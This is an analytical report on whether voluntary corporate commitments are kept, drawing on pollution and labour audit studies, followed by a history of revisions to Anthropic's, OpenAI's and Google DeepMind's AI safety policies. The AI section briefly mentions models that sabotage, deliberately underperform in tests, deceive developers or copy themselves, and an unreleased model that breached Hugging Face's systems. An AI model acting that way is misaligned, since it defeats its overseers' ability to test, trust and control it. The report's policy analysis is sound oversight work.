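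Such a wide margin suggests that the goal was too easy to test the companies. A cut of 1.5 trillion calories is only about 2.5% of what they sold in 2007. They made the pledge in 2010 but measured the cut from 2007, so it included three years that had already passed, among them a deep recession. A companion study by Ng and Popkin found that the calories households with children bought in packaged food were already falling before the pledge, and fell less afterwards than they would have if the earlier trend had continued. The companies clearly kept their promise, but there is little sign that it changed what they did.

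### What codes of ethics add

Codes of ethics are among the most common written promises companies make, and much of their wording is broad. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz (2008) reviewed 79 studies of whether these codes work. About 35% of the studies found codes effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study suggested that a code could do harm. The studies defined and measured success in very different ways, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

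Kaptein (2011) surveyed American employees about misconduct they had seen at work. Having a code made little difference to how much misconduct they reported, compared with how well the company communicated the code and whether senior and local managers acted on it. This fits the idea that precise wording helps staff to plan, since even a clear rule can't guide people who have never heard of it, and staff may ignore a rule that their manager ignores. The evidence is only moderately strong, because employees who like their employer may both praise its managers and report less misconduct.

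### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose a chemical company promises its neighbours, "We take gas leaks seriously and will act promptly to keep you safe." To make this promise checkable, the company has to state who will do what, when, and how anyone will know whether it was done.

| Element | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "We" | The shift supervisor at the Northside plant |
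| Action | "Act" | Shut down the ammonia line |
| Trigger | "Gas leaks" | Any sensor on the boundary fence reads above 25 parts per million |
| Date | "Promptly" | Within ten minutes, starting on 1 March 2027 |
| Evidence | None | The company publishes the full sensor log and all shutdown times every month |

A neighbour can now find any breach by comparing the sensor log with the shutdown times. The supervisor also knows what to do at three in the morning without asking whether a leak is serious enough to stop production.

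The company could still comply only on paper by putting its sensors on the side of the plant where the wind rarely blows. Most leaks would then never trigger the rule, and the log would still show good compliance. AI developers have a similar opportunity when they design and run the tests that determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, even if the threshold is a number, like xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions.

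The company could also shut the line down within ten minutes, wait for the reading to drop and start again without repairing the leak. Each shutdown would satisfy the wording, but the neighbours would keep breathing ammonia. The company could close this gap by promising not to restart the line until an engineer has found and repaired the leak. It could also state that the rule is meant to keep ammonia away from people's homes, so that neighbours can object to a trick that nobody foresaw. The placement of the sensors is harder to fix by wording alone, because the company knows the site better than its neighbours do. Someone other than the company would need to choose the positions.

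## Does checking by outsiders make companies keep commitments?

Companies usually choose and pay the outsiders who inspect them, which gives most inspectors a reason to please the company. For example, an engineering firm hired to decide where a chemical company's gas sensors should go has a reason to put them where the company would like them if it wants the contract again next year. An experiment in India measured how badly this arrangement distorts inspection results and what happens under different rules.

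### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator. An audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

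Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
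3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old rules. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the repeat readings put 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the repeat readings placed 19% there. Many auditors seem to have made up numbers low enough to pass without attracting attention.

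Under the old rules, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

Under the old rules, about 56% of readings were within the limit, but auditors reported about 84% as within it. If auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it, about two thirds of reported passes (56 of 84) were correct. That is only slightly better than the 56% rate for all readings, which someone could assume without an audit. Under the new rules, the same calculation gives about 92% of reported passes as correct.

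The plants also polluted less once better checking made the reports more accurate. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that more plants met the standard.

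The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It ordered a plant's power cut off, or threatened to close the plant, in more than 70% of cases where a pollution reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters, and they made nearly all the reductions in pollution.

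Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can accept higher pay and still write a false report. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor business, despite the back-checks. Some separate evidence supports paying for accuracy. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began. Something else might have caused the jump, but it would have had to happen at the same time and affect only those plants.

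The experiment is the strongest evidence available that the design of an audit matters, because plants were randomly assigned to the new rules. But it concerned legal limits, and the regulator could have a plant's water or electricity cut off. This had happened to about a tenth of the plants at least once in the year before the study. Few voluntary commitments are backed by comparable penalties. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period.

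### Responsible Care on its own

The American chemical industry tried the opposite approach, with no outside checks. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded in the late 1980s with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning, but it set no targets for reducing pollution. Companies set their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but by the end of the 1990s it had not expelled any for doing so.

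In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports from 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as a poor performer.

Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and their plants were dirtier than others of the same kind. After joining, these companies didn't improve faster than non-members. In the simpler estimates they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that the code hadn't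 caused.

King and Lenox suggest that membership made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones, since all of them had signed the same code. That would have helped the careless companies most.

Dirtier companies might also have joined because they found it harder to reduce pollution and hoped to learn from others, which would make the code look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods relies on whole companies joining, rather than single plants. Political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, for instance, might persuade Dow to join, but it shouldn't directly affect emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If emissions in Louisiana change after Dow joins, the code is a more plausible cause. The method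 fails if plants share what they learn about reducing pollution.

Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants. It found no difference on average in pollution relative to plant size, though some estimates for air pollution showed increases of 7% to 9%. The exact size of the harm is uncertain, but none of these studies found that the code reduced pollution on average.

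The code may have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for the same years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year among members. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's equipment and stops production, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A company therefore has reason to follow good advice on explosions whether or not anyone checks.

### Responsible Care with outside auditors

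In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to make outside certification compulsory. Phillips, who managed the programme, wrote in 2006 that progress had levelled off in some areas and that critics were calling for independent oversight. Regulations had also come to require most of what was in the code, and the share that went beyond them fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002. King and Lenox's research had a direct role in the reform, according to a government report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

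Some members objected to the cost of the change, and others feared that auditors would turn an ethical programme into a paperwork exercise. Some also pointed out that nobody had shown that such management systems improved performance. The association went ahead, and from 2005 accredited auditors had to certify each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants.

The objection about performance was well founded. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification became compulsory, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same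 comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on how often they happened or how serious they were.

These results don't contradict the Gujarat experiment, because auditors there measured pollution, while those under Responsible Care checked that a company had a system for setting goals, training staff and correcting mistakes. A company could have an excellent system for reaching modest goals. The new certification also lacked the Gujarat safeguards of randomly assigned auditors, central payment and surprise repeat measurements.

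The American Chemistry Council still uses outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo them and that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45% since 2017. Without a comparison with similar plants outside the programme, the 45% figure can't show what the audits contributed.

### ISO 14001

The research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more favourable. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental effects, plan improvements, assign responsibility and correct problems as they arise. Like the Responsible Care certificate, which borrowed from it, ISO 14001 concerns the management system and sets no limit on emissions. Facilities can declare their own compliance, but the organisation behind the standard strongly encourages outside audits. Around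 2000, setting up a system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and found that those with ISO 14001 certification complied better with government regulations than they would have without it. In *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the audits discourage deliberate violations, while the management system catches those caused by ignorance of the rules. They had no direct evidence for either mechanism, but the second is plausible because a plant that has never listed its legal duties will probably break some of them by accident.

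Certified companies also differ a great deal in how seriously they take the standard. Other research found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities, but performance did depend on how well a facility had put the standard into practice. Adoption can be merely symbolic, with staff writing the manuals before an audit and putting them away until the next one. The certificate is therefore less useful to an observer than signs that people use the system, such as a record of problems that the company found and corrected itself.

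According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, Michael Russo (2009) found that a facility's emissions fell the longer it operated under ISO 14001, and that early adopters had lower emissions. The system might take years to work, or facilities that only wanted a certificate might have dropped it sooner, which is the sorting problem again.

### Companies that expect to pass

The contrast between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care may be due more to who was audited than to what the auditors did. Facilities generally chose whether to seek ISO 14001, while every Responsible Care member had to accept certification, including those that would have preferred to avoid it. A company that expects to pass an audit has less to fear from one, so volunteers are likely to be better than average even before they are audited.

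Suppose 50 of 100 companies are reliable and keep 90% of their commitments, while the other 50 keep 40%. Outside checking has no effect on these rates, but 40 of the reliable companies agree to be checked and only 10 of the others do.

| | Reliable companies | Unreliable companies | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to checks | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Refuse checks | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| All companies | 50 | 50 | 65% |

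A researcher who found the difference of 30 percentage points between the first two groups might wrongly credit it to the auditors. Potoski and Prakash tried to avoid this mistake by controlling for each facility's compliance history and modelling the decision to join. These steps help, but as in the treaty studies, unmeasured differences such as a plant manager's attitude may remain.

An investor who only wants to predict compliance can still use the difference, because in this example a company's willingness to be inspected is good evidence that it will keep its word, even though the inspection itself is useless. But if a law or trade association makes checks compulsory, every company has an auditor, and the investor can predict compliance only from the overall rate of 65%. Making a voluntary check compulsory therefore helps only if the check itself changes behaviour or reveals something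 new.

### Audits of suppliers

Clothing and electronics companies often promise that their suppliers will treat workers decently, and they pay auditors to visit the factories. Some of these audits have missed deadly dangers. In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, about three weeks after the factory was certified under SA8000, a well-known labour standard.

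In a summary for managers, Harvard Business School applied the lesson of the Gujarat experiment to these audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, 2016) provides direct evidence from nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and when a member of the team had audited the factory before. Teams that were less experienced, less trained or all male also reported fewer violations.

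Nobody assigned these auditors at random or repeated their inspections, so some of the differences in their reports may reflect real differences between factories. Factories that pay for their own audits might have better conditions, for example. But it is hard to see why factories inspected by poorly trained teams would be safer. The finding on training also suggests that auditors need skill as well as a reason to be honest. In Gujarat, auditors mostly knew how to take a reading but lacked a reason to do it honestly. In a garment factory, an honest beginner may not notice that the time sheets look too neat or that workers are giving rehearsed answers.

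The results on repeat visits suggest that an auditor who returns every year knows the factory better but may also become friendly with its managers. Buyers can avoid this and still keep some of the knowledge by changing the auditors and passing on their files.

In later work on factory audits, the same three researchers found that suppliers improved more when highly trained auditors inspected them and when bad news about them was more likely to become public. Publicity gives both the supplier and its customers a reason to act on an auditor's report.

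### When regulators are also watching

Outside checks can come from the state as well as from hired auditors. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. A promise made under threat, like a pledge made to head off a law, may lose its purpose once the threat passes.

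Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep the new promise. This is some of the most direct evidence that track record predicts whether an organisation will keep a voluntary commitment. However, the facilities were promising to obey existing law, so the record and the promise covered closely related behaviour.

### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

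In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had checked working conditions in factories there for Western buyers, but had not checked whether the building was structurally sound. Clothing companies responded by setting up two inspection programmes. These make an unusually good comparison because they covered the same industry in the same country and started at almost the same time.

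More than 200 companies, many of them European, eventually joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement with two international trade union federations. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. Most of the large North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance had fewer than 30 members, and the companies ran it themselves. Its members signed an agreement with one another, but unions were not a party to it and could not enforce it.

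| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who governed it | Companies and unions equally | A board led by companies |
| Who could enforce the companies' promises | Unions, through binding arbitration | The Alliance itself |
| What it published | Inspection reports and detailed progress on repairs | Inspection reports, with less detail on progress |
| Penalty for a factory that refused repairs | Loss of business with all members | Loss of business with all members |
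| Reported repairs completed in 2018 | About 85% by May, about 90% by the end of the year | 93% by the end of the year |

The Alliance reported a slightly higher repair rate than the Accord, even though only the Accord was a binding agreement. But the Alliance had fewer factories to deal with, and its figure excludes nearly 180 that it had suspended. Some of those were presumably among the worst, so excluding them raises the repair rate, just as excluding dropped pledges raises a compliance rate. Both programmes also relied on the same threat. A factory that failed to make repairs could lose many of its largest customers at once, a much heavier penalty than a bad report from a single buyer.

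Experimental evidence suggests that company-led enforcement can work. Laura Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, studied 84 garment factories that supplied the Alliance's members. The Alliance enforced a Bangladeshi law on safety committees at a randomly chosen half of them. Enforcement increased compliance with the law and slightly improved measures of safety, mainly at factories that were already better managed.

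The Accord had the advantage of letting outsiders hold the clothing companies to their promises as well as inspect the factories. In 2016 the two union federations took two companies to arbitration in The Hague for failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both companies settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it towards repairs. No union could have brought such a case against an Alliance member under the Alliance's agreement.

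Publication also let outsiders check the inspection programmes themselves. In 2016 labour rights groups looked at the many factories that supplied members of both programmes, and compared the Accord's public records with the Alliance's ratings. They reported that many factories the Alliance described as on track still lacked safe exits or had serious structural problems. The groups had helped to bring about the Accord and were not neutral, but anyone could look up the records they used.

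### Which features matter

The strongest evidence concerns who selects and pays the checker. The Gujarat experiment and the study of supplier audits both found that checkers reported fewer problems when they depended on the company they inspected. But a company can pay for a check without controlling it. Accord members, for example, paid into a common budget, and no single company could dismiss an inspector for reporting too many problems.

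Which promises auditors can check depends on their access. Responsible Care's auditors could confirm that a company had a pollution policy, and the auditors who visited Rana Plaza could count working hours, but neither check covered what mattered most to the people nearby. The outside reviews of Anthropic's safety procedures have a similar limit, since following a procedure doesn't guarantee that it works. For Amazon soy, satellites could detect new clearings without the landowner's permission, so landowners couldn't limit the monitoring.

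Audits can reduce pollution even when the results aren't published. The Gujarat auditors sent their reports to the regulator rather than to the newspapers, and the dirtiest plants still cut their pollution. These plants feared the regulator because it could cut off their electricity. Publication probably matters most when no such authority exists, because pressure must then come from customers, journalists and unions, who can act only on what they can read. It also protects against a regulator or trade association that ignores bad reports.

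A bad finding also has to have consequences. In Gujarat, plants just above the pollution limit had little to fear from an accurate report and showed no clear change, although their auditors were much more honest than before. An association that depends on its members' fees will hesitate to expel them. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, argues that effective self-regulation depends on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and the early history of Responsible Care fits this well.

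If every company passes a checking scheme's inspections for ten years, either they are all complying or the inspections can't detect the ones that aren't. Repeating a few inspections without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, would show which is true.

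## How have AI developers rewritten their safety policies?

AI developers rewrite their safety policies often enough that it matters which version an inspector checks them against. An inspector who uses only the current version will miss any rule the developer has removed.

A revision loosens a policy if it allows something the old wording forbade, and tightens it if it forbids or requires something new. It clarifies the policy if it settles which of two readings the company meant, and only reorganises it if the same duties appear under different headings. Most new versions do more than one of these. Timing also matters, because a company gains more by loosening a rule that is about to apply than one that may never apply.

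### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Version 1.0, of 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, would be at ASL-3 and need much stronger protections. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models improved faster than it could build these protections. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

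The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, kept the pause clause but loosened many of the rules around it. For example, Version 2.0 required new tests after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, instead of three. Anthropic (2026) reports that its latest tests had run three days over the old limit and argues that a longer interval avoids rushed work.

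Anthropic also removed some numbers from its testing rules. The first version counted a model as safe only if one trained with about six times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would still fall below the threshold. Version 2.0 instead asked for informal estimates of what further training would add to a model's abilities, because Anthropic no longer thought it could calculate such a buffer with confidence. Version 2.0 also stopped requiring ASL-3 protections for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, and required only more testing and faster preparation.

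A footnote turned the emergency exception into a broader clause about competitors. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic also added reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, a role for outside experts in assessing them, and a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. None of its models had reached a threshold by then, so the looser rules did little to lighten its obligations right away.

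In February 2025 Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 protections. The next revision of its policy, version 2.1 of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. The lower, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher covered models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

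The same version dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic had developed models at the level below. Under that promise, tests for ASL-4 would have been due with the first ASL-3 model, which Anthropic released about seven weeks after this version. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

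Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated 14 May 2025, changed a single footnote about the ASL-3 security standard. The standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model, but version 2.1 had explicitly excluded one group, highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

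Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the biggest danger at this level came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. Even if that is right, the standard Anthropic met on 22 May was easier than the one it had published in March.

### The rewrite of February 2026

The central promise of Anthropic's safety policy barely changed until 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both describe the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with a different structure.

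The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

The difference is clearest in security. Version 2.2 required protection against theft by state-level attackers for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. The new policy recommends similar protection for the industry. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and AI tools that search those logs for threats. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic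 technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's pause clause remains only in promises that depend on competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Has Anthropic promised to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
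| All competitors that have or will soon have such models clearly have strong safeguards | Yes, until it matches their safeguards |
| Anthropic has no clear lead, and at least one of these competitors has weak safeguards | No |

The situation in the bottom row is probably the most likely in a close race. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it will then have to use its judgement. The old competitor clause required Anthropic to pause by default but allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival behaved badly. Now Anthropic must delay only if the facts about competitors are favourable and clear, though it can still choose to pause at any time.

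*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Even so, version 3.0 dropped a requirement that was in version 2.2.

When Anthropic made this change, its models were close to one of the old thresholds, AI R&D-4. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, it had announced that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the main dangers from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them, but would not have automatically triggered a pause. Anthropic was already doing much of this work voluntarily, having published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6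 on the day of the announcement.

The new policy drops the threshold for automating entry-level research. It does cover AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. This category may include less capable models, but Anthropic's own plan for it is mainly to report the risks.

Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, stating how dangerous its models are in absolute terms, even if it thinks other developers' models are just as dangerous. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with competitors, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report that covers a highly capable model if the public version omits important information. Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals, which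 it says it will try not to weaken just because it can't reach them.

The rewrite therefore loosened the rules on what Anthropic may build but required it to disclose more. Outsiders can now learn more about the risks Anthropic takes, but they have fewer grounds for saying that taking those risks violates its policy.

### Anthropic's later revisions

Four more versions followed within five months. Version 3.1, dated 2 April 2026, changed the threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.0 had referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning. That threshold is harder to reach because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily produce twice the progress. If AI systems would normally become 9 times as powerful in a year, measured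 by effective compute, doubling the rate means they become 81 times as powerful. Anthropic described the changes as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that the change to the threshold was partly substantive.

Version 3.2, of 29 April, clearly tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now applies to a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The corresponding threshold in 2025 concerned help for state programmes. The new wording also covers private teams, but a model has to do more for them to meet the threshold, so the change is hard to call tighter or looser overall.

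Version 3.4, of 8 July, narrowed the AI research threshold again. AI must double the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, and the resulting rate must now also be about twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold would therefore not be met if progress would have slowed to half its usual speed and AI tools only brought it back to normal. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture progress that feeds on itself and keeps speeding up.

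Both the promises to delay and the compulsory outside reviews depend on this definition, because they apply only to models that cross the threshold. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That month, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

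Version 3.4 also changed Anthropic's promise to show the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. However, it must now disclose every redaction in the public version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the policy changes since the previous report.

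Since July, the new promises have appeared outside the main policy. On 19 October, Anthropic added to its Roadmap the goal of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent voluntary steps as ones it hopes "to formalize over time".

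The waiting period is precise, at 14 days, and does not depend on what competitors do. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it calls the arrangement an experiment. Amodei also proposes that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that even six generations of models would add only 84 days of delay in total. That seems a fair criticism of the length, but the promise is still an addition, since version 3.4 required no wait.

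### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) called the first, a beta dated 18 December 2023, a "living document". It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, before and after safeguards. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if every risk was Medium or lower after safeguards, and to develop a model further only if every risk was High or lower.

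Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, removed persuasion from the list of risk categories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability now had to meet five criteria to be listed, including being measurable, severe, and immediate or irreversible in its effects. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. The beta version had defined Critical persuasion as the ability to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI had rated several of its models Medium for persuasion since August 2024, one level below the rating that would have blocked their release under the old rules.

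Version 2 also added a competitor clause, under which OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements (2025)*, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions.

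OpenAI also loosened its rule on stopping development. The beta version allowed development to continue only after safeguards had reduced a Critical risk, while the pause clause in version 2 requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards. How much this changes in practice depends on how strictly OpenAI applies its separate rule on safeguards during development.

In other areas version 2 went further than the beta. It made AI that improves itself a separate category and listed less understood dangers for further research, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for showing that a risk has been sufficiently reduced. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, welcomes the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the beta had covered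 in a single sentence. It also criticizes version 2 for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Some of OpenAI's models were close to the High threshold for biology by this time. In February 2025 the company had said that they were nearly able to help novices create known biological threats, and that July it treated a model as High in this area for the first time.

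On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which also discussed a recent incident in which another unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI had also paused some training.

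OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026. It used the existing framework when it declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors its models, but is not a new version of the framework. The document OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws is not a new version either, since OpenAI (2026) states there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The rewrite could therefore still make the framework stricter or looser. The safeguards OpenAI announced in August were stricter than before, with more monitoring and earlier security measures during development.

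### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework set out "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds, in four areas, along with tests meant to give an early warning before a model reached them. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching the critical level without them. This alternative made its pause clause weaker than Anthropic's.

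Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety policy, dated 4 February 2025, recommended a security level for each critical capability and added a section on models that might deliberately deceive their developers. Google DeepMind also described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. None of its models had reached a critical level when it added this competitor clause. A year later, Anthropic also separated its recommendations for the industry from its own plans.

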